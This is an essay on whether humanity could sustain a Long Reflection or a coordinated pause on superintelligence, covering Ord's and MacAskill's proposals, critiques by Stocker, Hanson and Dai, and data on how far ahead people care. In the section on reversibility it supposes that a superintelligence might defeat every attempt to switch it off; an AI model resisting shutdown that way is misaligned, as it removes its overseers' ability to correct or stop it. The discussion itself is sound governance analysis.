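# Human behaviour and institutional inertia as obstacles to a Long Reflection or a coordinated pause

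## What do a Long Reflection and a coordinated pause ask of people?

The Long Reflection is a proposed period of centuries or more in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, delays its largest irreversible choices while it works out what is of value. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord set out the idea in interviews and books from 2018 onwards. A coordinated pause is a smaller, nearer-term proposal for the governments and companies able to build the most dangerous technologies to agree to stop building them for a time. Its advocates mostly have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all kinds of thinking.

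Both proposals need a great many people to refrain from something they could do, and that some of them badly want to do. One reader on an online forum called the Long Reflection "utterly impractical and unrealistic without major changes to how humans act". The strength of this objection depends on the version of the proposal, because the versions differ widely in what people would give up and for how long.

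### Ord's three stages

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that technology has given humanity the capacity to destroy itself, while its wisdom, foresight and coordination have lagged behind. He expects humanity to either protect its future or lose it within the next few centuries. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold the Long Reflection, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential, which might include settling other star systems.

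The forum post *What is existential security* collects Ord's definitions. An existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would do that, as would an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and Ord uses arithmetic to show how much depends on it staying low. If humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If each century's risk were instead a tenth smaller than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would never add up to more than 10%, and humanity would have about a 90.5% chance of surviving all of them.

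With a steady risk of 1% per century, the same arithmetic gives humanity roughly a 37% chance of getting through a reflection of 10,000 years and practically no chance of getting through one of a million. Security therefore has to come before reflection, because waiting that long makes sense only once the risk is close to zero.

The first stage in Ord's account involves "major changes to our norms and institutions" that give humanity the prudence and patience it needs. He and the forum critic therefore agree that people would have to change a great deal, but they disagree about whether anyone can bring that change about.

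Ord writes that humanity will have "room to breathe" once security is in place. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes his account of the reflection's aim. Ideally, the reflection ends with the true answer about which future is best. If moral questions have no true answers, the aim is the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge even then, the aim is the best available compromise between the remaining views. Ord mentions deals in which rival worldviews divide up the galaxies.

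The blogger asks who "we" refers to. Ord compares the Long Reflection to the Renaissance, and most people alive then had no part in it. A minority could likewise do the thinking on everyone's behalf, but everyone would have to wait. A ban on settling the galaxy would bind people who have no interest in moral philosophy, and one determined expedition would break it.

### MacAskill's versions

MacAskill described the idea two years before Ord's book, in an interview Wiblin and Harris published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He imagined a world with almost no risk of extinction and far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than today's. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, and nobody would move to the stars in the meantime. He wanted as little as possible to be settled when the period began,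 including how people reason about ethics.

Later that year he gave a longer account in *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. He now suggested a longer period, "a million years or something". AI systems would supply moral arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience to learn from, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient machines to work out what is right and then do it, since that would close off every other option at once.

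MacAskill, the idea's first advocate, accepted much of the objection about feasibility from the outset. He told the interviewer that the Long Reflection was "very unlikely" to play out that way. He assumed by default that carefully coordinated action by many nations and billions of people does not happen, with the eradication of smallpox as a rare exception. He still hoped that careful work could raise the odds.

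MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) focuses largely on the danger of lock-in, in which an arrangement of values or power becomes so fixed that later people cannot realistically undo it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), part of a critical series on the book, quotes his comparison of society to molten glass, which can be shaped while it is hot but hardly at all once it has set. His historical example is China, where many schools of philosophy competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought, but ideological change had become much harder by the Song dynasty. He believes the whole world is now in a similarly fluid period and that technology could end it. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces his warning that advanced AI could let those in power fix their values indefinitely.

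According to a review in Prospect, the book's answer to this danger is a society that values moral exploration and lets different opinions keep competing. This is much less demanding than ten thousand years of restraint, because people need only keep the debate open, and most of them could get on with their lives meanwhile.

### Why wait, and for how long?

The case for waiting begins with past moral mistakes. In a passage reprinted by MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. People today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling. Ord (2020), in *Book Excerpt // The Long Reflection*, suggests the treatment of animals as a possible example, noting that people only recently recognised the harm that industry does to billions of them. *For A Deep Reflection*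 adds that if people had begun settling space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers leaving today might take factory farming.

Small moral errors could matter too. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill compares two similar forms of utilitarianism, one that counts pleasure and one that counts satisfied preferences. In practice they imply much the same actions today, because people usually want what makes their lives feel better. A civilisation with hardly any technological limits could pursue either goal to its extreme, and the two results might have little in common. Choosing the wrong goal would then lose most of the future's potential value.

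Delay looks minor compared with losses of that size. MacAskill's figures are that Earth could stay habitable for up to a billion years and that the stars will burn out in a hundred trillion. A million-year delay is the same share of a hundred trillion years as 25 seconds is of an 80-year life. He compares the Long Reflection to a young person thinking for a while before committing to a career.

This explains why the proposed lengths vary so wildly. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists them side by side:

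- Ord: "centuries (or more)"
- Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute: perhaps tens of thousands of years
- Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk and philosophy: thousands or millions of years
- MacAskill: perhaps a million years

The numbers on that list are how much time people think the question would be worth, not estimates of how long it would take to finish ethics. The million years is an amount of time that humanity could spare. An institution that lasted a few centuries would satisfy Ord's 2020 wording.

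*For A Deep Reflection* offers a much shorter wait. It argues that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply and in bulk, a few years of machine-assisted thinking might achieve more than a thousand years of human thinking. Governments know how to plan a few years ahead. But people would first have to build very capable AI and trust it to help them reason about ethics.

All of this assumes that reflection improves moral views. MacAskill accepts that someone who expects no progress from moral philosophy will reject his conclusion. A reader replying to *For A Deep Reflection* raises the related worry that any step of an argument can be wrong, so long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless they are tested against experience. The reader concludes that people would do better to reflect while they expand. This objection has some merit, and it counts against spending a thousand years on thought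 alone. But people learn best from trial and error when they can stop a failed trial, and it would be hard to recall settlers already halfway to another star.

### How much would have to stop?

On a broad reading, the Long Reflection halts nearly all change that later generations would find very hard to reverse. The economist Robin Hanson read it this way and concluded that it would require something like a world government. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach or sustain such a period. Hard-to-reverse changes are common in ordinary life. A drug that stopped ageing would be one, since few societies would give it up after two generations had grown used to it. Enforcing the broad reading would mean supervising medicine, commerce and a large part of politics for centuries.

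On the narrow reading, a Long Reflection would postpone only a few radical steps, chiefly superintelligence and interstellar settlement, and everything else would go on. The early statements tend to support this reading but don't quite require it. Ord wrote of "major irreversible changes to our future", and MacAskill, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, spoke of "drastic" actions "like spreading to the stars". But in the first 2018 interview, MacAskill said people would hold off from building civilisation "in one particular way", which could cover almost anything.

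Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies safely and that fixing those flaws will take a long time. In discussing it, Dai asked Ord whether he had meant the Long Reflection to come before or after superintelligence. Ord replied in 2026 that he meant before, because humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence and could develop narrower, safer tools in the meantime. His examples were Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. He called it a "straw man" to say that the Long Reflection would ban all new technology until the reflection was over or somebody had proved the technology safe. A potentially existential technology would wait until people were sure that its risk was low, found a low-risk version, or established that the risk was unavoidable. They could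 then adopt it if they judged it worth having, so restrictions could lift one at a time under Ord's version.

Ord wants the Long Reflection to have no formal structure. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved moral views over three thousand years without one, often when very few people were free to take part, and that a designed process might get stuck where a messy one would not. Ideally, the period would last thousands of years. He had calculated an upper limit of millions of years, after which delay starts to use up an appreciable share of the future.

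He added that he thought MacAskill, too, had placed the reflection before superintelligence. But in 2018, when the Future of Life Institute's interviewer described a timeline that ran through general AI and possibly superintelligence before the reflection began, MacAskill answered, "Yeah, then comes the million years of philosophy". His first description already assumed vast intelligence. The order affects how feasible the reflection is. A reflection that follows superintelligence could use enormously capable machines to help keep the peace and speed up the argument. People would have to sustain an earlier reflection without that help, while holding back a technology that its builders may expect to bring them great wealth and power.

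The proposal therefore sounds much less absurd on the narrow reading. Farmers, doctors and most engineers would hardly notice it. But everyone capable of breaking its short list of prohibitions would have to obey them for a period comparable to the whole history of recorded philosophy.

### Pause, moratorium and slowdown

Many advocates of a coordinated pause also want the first prohibition on that list, the ban on superintelligence. People use "pause" for arrangements that would work quite differently from one another.

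In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord distinguishes a pause, which ends unless someone decides to extend it, from a moratorium, which continues until people decide that there is a good enough case for lifting it. People worried about AI must therefore win the argument again each time a pause runs out, while a moratorium puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to build.

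Ord prefers the moratorium because he thinks humanity has not established that it can build superintelligence safely or that anyone has the right to try. He would not leave the decision to Silicon Valley, or even to the West, and thinks building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He does not yet know where to draw the line. One option is a ceiling on what AI systems can do, and another is a cap on the computing power developers may use for AI research done by AI. He also mentions a speed limit on yearly gains in capability, which would slow progress rather than stop it.

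A slowdown is any measure that delays a technology without stopping it. Safety rules, legal liability and limits on computing power can all do this. A single government or company can adopt one alone, and even a measure with gaps causes some delay. But a single capable developer outside a moratorium can defeat its purpose.

Dai complains that proposals for an AI pause don't specify how long it should last or what it is for. One of his readers answered that advocates leave this open on purpose because they disagree about the solution, and nearly every proposed solution needs time. This makes a pause easier to join than a Long Reflection, which requires people to accept a particular reason for waiting, but it also leaves the parties with no agreed test of when they have waited long enough.

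| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who must comply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Reflection, broad reading | Nearly all change that is hard to reverse | Centuries to a million years | Practically everyone | An answer about what is of value, or a compromise |
| Long Reflection, narrow reading | Radical steps such as superintelligence and interstellar settlement | Ideally thousands of years | Anyone able to take those steps | The same, though single technologies may return earlier if the risk is low or unavoidable |
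| Deep Reflection | Large-scale settlement and transformation of space | Perhaps a few years, with advanced AI | Anyone able to settle space | A considered plan |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Development beyond an agreed line | No fixed term | Every capable state and developer | A decision that the case for lifting it is good enough |
| Pause | Development beyond an agreed line | A fixed term, which the parties may extend | Every capable state and developer | The end of the term |
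| Slowdown | Nothing; progress takes longer | As long as the measures last | Whoever each measure covers | Repeal, or developers finding a way round |

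## Can the world be made safe first without deciding what was to be postponed?

Ord's plan puts safety first, reflection second and irreversible commitments last. Stocker, writing in 2020, a few months after Ord's book came out, argued that nobody could keep to that order, because the steps towards safety would already commit humanity. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The reflection can begin only once existential risk is close to zero.
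2. Getting the risk that low will take radically different political structures, and perhaps people who have altered their own minds or bodies.
3. Such changes would be very hard to undo, and whether to make them is one of the main questions for the reflection.
4. So humanity cannot reach the reflection without first making some of the choices it meant to postpone.

Stocker worries especially about suffering risks, meaning the chance of creating a society with astronomical amounts of suffering. His example is a slave-owning oligarchy that rules the galaxy. He doubts that people could eliminate every risk of extinction without affecting the risk of such a society in ways they couldn't predict.

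Under Ord's definitions, a permanent tyranny that made extinction impossible would not count as existential security, because it would be an unrecoverable dystopia. But many political orders are neither tyrannies nor close to the best that people could manage. Humanity could settle into one of these for the sake of safety and meet Ord's definition of existential security, but still have made an enormous choice without much thought.

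### Nuclear war as a test case

Stocker illustrates his argument with nuclear war, which he considers the best understood of Ord's risks. People know how the weapons work, and the danger comes from how governments behave towards one another. He thinks eliminating that danger might require a global government, or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would largely settle who rules whom. He suspects that addressing the risks from pandemics and from AI with goals hostile to ours could also require political changes.

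Whether nuclear war forces this choice depends on how safe the world has to be. Stocker started from MacAskill's remark about reducing extinction risk to "basically zero". Ord sets a looser standard. In passages reproduced in *What is existential security*, he calls zero an impossible target and warns that trying to reach it may backfire. He prefers to treat risk as a budget that humanity has to spread over its whole future.

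Nuclear war accounts for little of that budget on Ord's own estimates. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Together these give a risk of 1 in 1,000, compared with his figure of 1 in 6 for all existential risks this century. He had expected the nuclear figure to be higher before he researched his book. He lowered it mainly because the scientists now working on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, don't see how it could kill everyone. He also found it hard to explain why a place like New Zealand would collapse.

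A steady risk of 1 in 1,000 per century adds up to about 1% over a thousand years and a little under 10% over ten thousand. So if Ord is right, humanity could start a reflection lasting several centuries without first eliminating nuclear arsenals or founding a world government.

The other half of his estimate is a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war per century, which compounds to about 40% over a thousand years and more than 99% over ten thousand. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but it is much harder to believe that a worldwide agreement not to build superintelligence would survive too, or that the survivors would resume debating ethics where they had left off. A reflection of thousands of years therefore needs lasting peace between the great powers, which goes well beyond existential security. Stocker's claim about new political structures looks much stronger when applied to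 lasting peace than to survival.

Some safety measures fall well short of a world state. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line after the Cuban Missile Crisis because slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous. In the same interview, Ord made the similarly modest proposal that the United States and Russia renew New START, a disarmament treaty then close to expiring, and revive the INF treaty, which they had already let lapse. Arms treaties don't settle who should govern the world, and a later generation can drop them if it thinks of something better.

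It can also drop them for worse reasons, as the fate of the INF treaty suggests. This is the difficulty that Stocker found. Safety measures that later people can easily undo may not last as long as the wait, and making them impossible to undo means choosing on those people's behalf.

### Must people change themselves first?

Stocker's second example is MacAskill's 2018 suggestion that people taking part in the reflection might have augmented their intellects. Whether humans should remake themselves is surely a question for the reflection, and Stocker asks whether people who had already done so might have put the best possible future out of reach. *The Precipice* gives him some support, since Ord's examples of bold steps that could lock in much of humanity's course include genetic improvement of human biology.

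MacAskill thought only that augmentation might come first, but the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* that something like it has to. People favour themselves and those close to them, and it is much easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill or injure a crowd of people on any given day, but hardly anyone could save as many. As technology makes people more powerful, they also do more harm by accident or as a side effect. Persson and Savulescu conclude that safeguarding the future requires moral enhancement, including biological enhancement, to counteract this partiality. People might also need to become better at prediction.

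If they are right, Ord's plan is circular, because people would have to alter human nature before considering whether to alter it. But the article gives much better grounds for thinking that partiality makes cooperation difficult than for thinking that only biology can overcome it. People eradicated smallpox despite their partiality. They have also long used schools, laws and religion to try to make one another less selfish, and these do not raise Stocker's problem in anything like the same way, since children can reject what their parents taught them.

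### Changes that nobody decides on

Stocker's objection to the plan concerns what people must do to become safe. In 2021 Robin Hanson raised a different objection, about what they must do while they wait.

Hanson observes that people make many small, local choices in similar ways at similar times, and that what one person does changes what others expect and want. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change so broad and deep that it would be extremely hard to reverse, even if reversing it remained possible in principle. He thinks this happens all the time.

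No one decided, for example, that North American cities should depend on the car. Households bought cars because they were useful. Shops and employers then moved to places where drivers could park, and tram lines lost passengers and closed, which gave the next household more reason to buy a car. Builders put up suburbs where people could hardly live without driving. A determined government could still reverse this, but it would have to rebuild a large share of the places where its citizens live and work. To prevent it, someone around 1910 would have had to foresee the outcome and stop millions of people from buying a machine that plainly made their lives easier.

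Hanson argues that preventing every change of this kind for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. He thinks coordination that strong would deserve the name "world government". He adds that a society which allowed only the changes that philosophical debate required would already have changed enormously. Its members would grow used to a static world, and many would come to think it proper. He fears that such a regime might never end.

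Hanson's comparison slightly weakens Stocker's argument, because it implies that the world could deal with nuclear war and pandemics through something less than world government. But both critics conclude that people would create an extraordinarily powerful political order before they had the chance to reflect on whether they wanted one.

### Does postponing only a few things solve the problem?

On the narrow reading, a Long Reflection postpones superintelligence, interstellar settlement and perhaps a few other radical steps. A new technology comparable to the car could still spread as cars did. This is a good answer to Hanson's argument about world government, because that argument depends on someone trying to stop nearly all lasting change.

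Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to give themselves longer to consider especially important choices. A moratorium on superintelligence fits that description fairly well, provided the moratorium isn't too long. The remaining disagreement is mostly about duration, because Ord would ideally like the wait to last thousands of years.

But if everything else goes on changing, people's values and relative power will change too. The reflection is supposed to let good arguments determine what humanity does next. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called moral argument one of many forces acting on what people believe, and "a weak force, unfortunately". Over a wait of a thousand years, economic growth, migration, war and differences in birth rates could all do more than philosophers' arguments to determine which values prevail.

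Even small differences in growth matter over such a period. If one country's economy grew by 1% a year more than its rival's, it would become about twenty times larger relative to that rival over three centuries. The faster-growing country might then be able to dictate what happened when a ban on superintelligence ended, even if no one had broken the ban or sent a ship to another star.

In passages from *What We Owe the Future* quoted on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill rules out leaving the future entirely to take its own course, because cultural evolution would then decide how it went, and the ideologies best at gaining military power and eliminating their rivals would suppress the rest. He mentions international norms or laws, modelled on antitrust laws, to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to fix some institutions and ideas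 in place to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values.

The narrow reading is attractive because it needs only a short list of prohibitions, and a limit on countries' populations would go far beyond that list. Some authority would have to set the limit and enforce it against the largest states. Hanson replies in the same post that central powers strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could end up fixing everyone's values. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this risk in his proposals. Persson and Savulescu see a difficulty even in a commitment to tolerance, the mildest thing MacAskill might fix in place, because a tolerant society gives intolerant movements room to grow, and one of them might eventually win.

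Ord tolerates more drift than MacAskill does. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity followed a bad path for millions of years but could still turn back, he would call that a failure to achieve its potential, not an existential catastrophe. His view is consistent, but it means a world could have existential security in his sense and still be drifting towards an awful outcome. The narrow reading keeps the largest choices open, but whether people will be any better placed to make them after a thousand years depends on how much argument can influence them compared with everything else that changes minds.

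A much shorter reflection would leave less time for drift. Stocker considers an extreme case in which the reflection might take only days, if computing power alone could settle moral questions. All the humans who have ever lived have together performed an estimated total of around 10<sup>36</sup> mental computations. A computer the size of a planet could in theory perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, matching that total in about a millionth of a second. But Stocker points out that people would still have to build the computer, and could make a disastrous choice before they finished it. Ord has a further reason not to rely on such a computer, since he wants the reflection to come before superintelligence.

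### Costly to undo, or impossible?

Another reply to Hanson is that he conflates changes that are hard to reverse with changes that are impossible to reverse. A Long Reflection might freely permit the first kind and prohibit only the second.

Taken literally, a rule against irreversible changes would prohibit very little. With enough money and cooperation, people could undo almost anything short of extinction. They could rebuild the suburbs, break up a world government or persuade everybody to give up a drug. If all of these changes count as reversible, the rule is little help in deciding what to postpone.

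Still, the distinction works well for the two steps Ord most wants to delay. A ship that left for another galaxy at close to the speed of light could not be recalled, because nothing sent after it could catch up in any useful time. A superintelligence might be able to defeat every attempt to switch it off. In both cases, the main obstacle to reversing the step would be the creation's ability to stay out of people's reach, rather than money.

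That suggests judging a change by whether it gives anyone the power to block its reversal, rather than by how much reversing it would cost. Undoing the spread of the car would be very expensive, but a city can still build tramways. A world government with the only army, however, could stop its subjects from dissolving it. By this test, Hanson's ordinary changes are mostly tolerable, while Stocker's example of a single power with a nuclear monopoly looks as serious as he thought.

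A change can also be hard to undo even when no one defends it by force. Stocker suggests that Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. People in a Long Reflection would likewise depend on whatever arrangements had made it possible. If they owed several centuries of peace to a world government, they might find it difficult to judge that government fairly, even if they were free to abolish it.

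### How small can the constraints be?

Ord never proposed a world government, and in *The Precipice* he warns that one could raise existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would do better with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everybody's future.

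A comparison in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, shows why he is right to want so little. In its hypothetical world, small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

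Suppose a future without that government is worth 100 if humanity survives. Leaving the 1% risk in place gives an expected value of 99. Creating the government eliminates the risk but gives a certain 95, so it is the worse choice. With the same 5% loss, a world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30, which is below that threshold, and the total existential risk at 1 in 6, which is well above it. The 5% loss is an invented number, and nobody knows how to measure the real one, but the example shows that a safety measure can do more expected harm than the danger it removes.

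Even if constraints are kept to a minimum, how small that minimum is depends on the technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and making them takes large facilities that are difficult to hide. With engineered pandemics, by contrast, Ord guesses that more of the risk over the century will come from small groups and individuals than from states at war. A constraint on "actors in one or two countries" would then have to cover laboratories and suppliers in practically every country.

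The existing treaty falls far short of this. Ord pointed out in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and less money than an average McDonald's restaurant. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for years after signing the convention, and checking compliance is harder than with nuclear weapons. One of Ord's suggestions is to require every company that makes custom DNA to screen its orders for dangerous pathogens. This would be a light burden and wouldn't impose a way of life on anybody. If cheap equipment later let people make DNA at home, the same level of safety might require monitoring a great many homes.

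Ord's reply therefore saves the plan only if a few rules remain enough to control the dangerous technologies. That may well be true of superintelligence while its developers need huge data centres. It is less clear for biology, and no one can say what it would take to control technologies that don't exist yet.

Even a modest institution with real powers to govern existential risk would need states to give up some sovereignty. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* argues that states will not do this lightly, and that their support would have to be strong and lasting. The essay cites national constitutions as grounds for hope, since some have constrained governments for hundreds of years. Constitutions are also a helpful comparison for Stocker's problem, because most set out how later generations can amend them. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly suggests that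 major international laws and treaties could include clauses that make them lapse unless governments approve them again.

Such clauses would let people create institutions before the reflection without binding everyone who came after. They would also give opponents a regular opportunity to end the protection, and one failed vote might be enough. Making renewal easier would reduce that danger but make the institutions more likely to become permanent. The EA Forum entry on the Long Reflection concludes from trade-offs like this that, if every reduction in risk may close off some options, it may make little sense to divide humanity's strategy into two separate, successive stages.

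### Putting out the fires first

Wei Dai doubts the order for a different reason. In the 2026 discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai told Ord that humanity may become secure only after it has largely corrected its own flaws. These flaws include being easy to manipulate, caring a great deal about status and power, and failing to notice how bad people are at philosophy and long-term strategy. Even if it dealt with every external danger, a humanity with these flaws might still ruin the reflection by sliding into beliefs it never escaped, or by becoming overconfident and ending the process too early. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's potential, which Ord defines as an existential catastrophe.

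Dai's argument is more fundamental than Stocker's. Stocker thinks achieving security requires making choices that people should postpone. Dai thinks security might result from a successful reflection, in which case nobody could have it beforehand.

Ord agreed that traps might appear during the reflection and said it was a simplification to speak of eliminating them all first and reflecting afterwards. But he considered his order "roughly right", and compared it to putting out the current fires and building good defences against new ones before sitting down to think. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Because he doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, he is also less worried that a mistake in setting it up would doom everything that followed.

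His confidence that traps move slowly is the weakest part of this answer. Some bad ideas have taken over whole countries within a few years, and a government with modern surveillance could make one hard to dislodge. Still, Dai's worry is no reason to leave urgent dangers unaddressed while humanity improves itself, and Dai does not suggest that humanity should.

The fire comparison fits some dangers better than others. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities had the pipe repaired and renewed the laboratory's licence, but two weeks later the virus leaked again. People with very different ideas about the good life could agree to fix that pipe properly without committing their descendants to anything. They would find it much harder to agree on a body with the power to inspect every laboratory in the world, because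 they would first have to decide who should control it.

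## Would the people living through it keep it up?

Even if humanity became safe and agreed on a short list of things not to do, people would have to keep to that agreement. Stocker asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to sacrifice their own interests for people further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He gets 500 by dividing MacAskill's 10,000 years into 20-year generations. The Great Pyramid is about 4,500 years old, so the comparison holds for a little over half of that period.

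Stocker also doubts that it would be right to ask people to keep up a Long Reflection. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who, writing after the failed revolutions of 1848, objected to treating living people as "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are the carved women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples.) Herzen thought that a goal had to be closer, and had to offer the labourer at least a wage or some pleasure in the work. Stocker says that philosophers might have a wonderful time during a Long Reflection, but many other people would give up gains they could have had.

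On the narrow reading, Herzen's demand is fairly easy to meet, because people who are barred from building superintelligence or leaving for another star can still grow richer and healthier. In an online debate about the Long Reflection, one contributor guessed that during a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI, poverty would keep falling and medicine would keep improving, only more slowly. Those are decent gains, but how satisfied people feel with them depends on what they believe they are missing.

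### Where restraint would hurt

Another contributor to that debate imagined that scientists could learn to stop ageing within a century. A government would then have to tell its citizens that it would fund research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid anything that let people live past 120. It would have to keep that ban for thousands of years, until someone had worked out whether an ageless society was a good idea. The contributor thought this unrealistic, and it is hard to disagree. But they accepted that people could delay a technology that is expensive to develop and does little for anyone's private interests.

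A ban on interstellar settlement would take almost nothing from the people who would have paid for a voyage, because they would probably die before it arrived. Banning life extension, however, would require every citizen to die at about the usual age while the debate continued.

Superintelligence is more like the ageing drug than the starship, because some people expect it to produce the drug. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates what people already alive would lose by waiting. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%.

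That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, some delay is often worthwhile, but in most of his cases only a few years at most. About 170,000 people die every day, and the old and the sick may not live to benefit from a later launch. He concludes that they have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and that the poor and the miserable do too, because they have less to lose.

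Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper, and the 1,400 years is an assumption about what superintelligence would deliver. He also grants that people care about more than their own lifespans, and that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for haste abhorrent. In *full speed ahead*, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom disagree more about which course is likelier to provide a long life than about the value of one.

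Still, every generation could make the selfish argument for ending a wait, and it would appeal most to the people with the least time left. If the wait lasted thousands of years, which is Ord's ideal, everyone now alive and their great-grandchildren would die before it ended.

### Impatience and indifference

Economists use a discount rate to describe how people weigh the future. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit *t* years away counts for 1/1.01<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value. A benefit 100 years away counts for about 37%, and one 1,000 years away for about 0.005%.

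No plausible stakes stay large for long if the future is discounted at 1% a year. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote an estimate by Bostrom that humanity's future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. At that discount rate, 10<sup>16</sup> lives about 3,700 years from now would together count for as much as one life today. MacAskill's view that 10,000 years of waiting is nothing beside the billions of years humanity may have works only for someone who discounts the future very little or not at all.

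People may not discount at a constant rate, however. If the rate starts at 1% but falls as the benefit gets more distant, so that the weight is 1/(1 + 0.01*t*), the far future keeps much more of its value:

| Years until the benefit | Weight at a constant 1% a year | Weight if the rate falls with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 300 | 5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

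Both impatience and caring less about strangers can produce numbers like these. Impatience is a preference for having good things sooner, in one's own life as much as in anyone else's. Caring less about strangers is separate from any preference about timing. A man who saves for forty years towards his pension and leaves his house to his daughter is not impatient, but he may feel nothing for the people of the year 5000.

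Impatience can favour a pause. When Bostrom adds a 3% discount rate to his basic model, the best date to launch superintelligence moves later, because discounting reduces the value of the extra centuries of life but hardly changes how much the danger of dying soon counts. If life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, impatience favours an earlier launch. Indifference to strangers is a bigger threat to a Long Reflection than impatience, because the people who benefit from its conclusions will be strangers to nearly everyone who waited for them.

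In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both attitudes by asking 1,615 Swedish adults to divide a fixed, imaginary stock of resources between people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. On average, respondents gave less to each later group. The best-fitting curve combined a special preference for the present generation with a gradual decline after it, but it fitted only slightly better than a constant discount rate. If that pattern is real, much of the difficulty is in getting people to give up anything for future generations, and it is only somewhat greater when the beneficiaries live in 2500 rather than 2300.

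Whether people ought to discount the future is a separate matter. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* cites Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's argument that a life does not matter less because it comes later. It also points out that discounting is hard to avoid in practice, because the effects of an action become harder to predict further into the future. During a Long Reflection, each generation would be unable to predict, among other things, how its successors would behave, and a sacrifice made in year 200 would be wasted if people gave up in year 300.

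### How far ahead people care

When asked directly, Americans say they care about future generations for a couple of centuries or more. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,876 Americans in five studies. They started from a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) principle that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come. Most participants thought society should consider about nine generations, or 225 years. The roughly one-fifth who care about distant generations as much as near ones said about nineteen. When participants divided 100 points of moral concern across time, they gave almost none to anyone born more than fifty generations, or 1,250 years, ahead.

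These averages are only a rough guide, because individual answers varied so much that a few very large ones must have pulled them up. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (2026), Law, Young and Syropoulos later put a similar question to a sample that roughly matched the American population. Two of them report in The Conversation (2026) that respondents wanted society to think 16 generations ahead, and extended at least some moral concern to people 28 generations away, about 700 years. Both horizons are long enough to cover a reflection of two or three centuries, the least that Ord's wording allows, but fall far short of 10,000 years.

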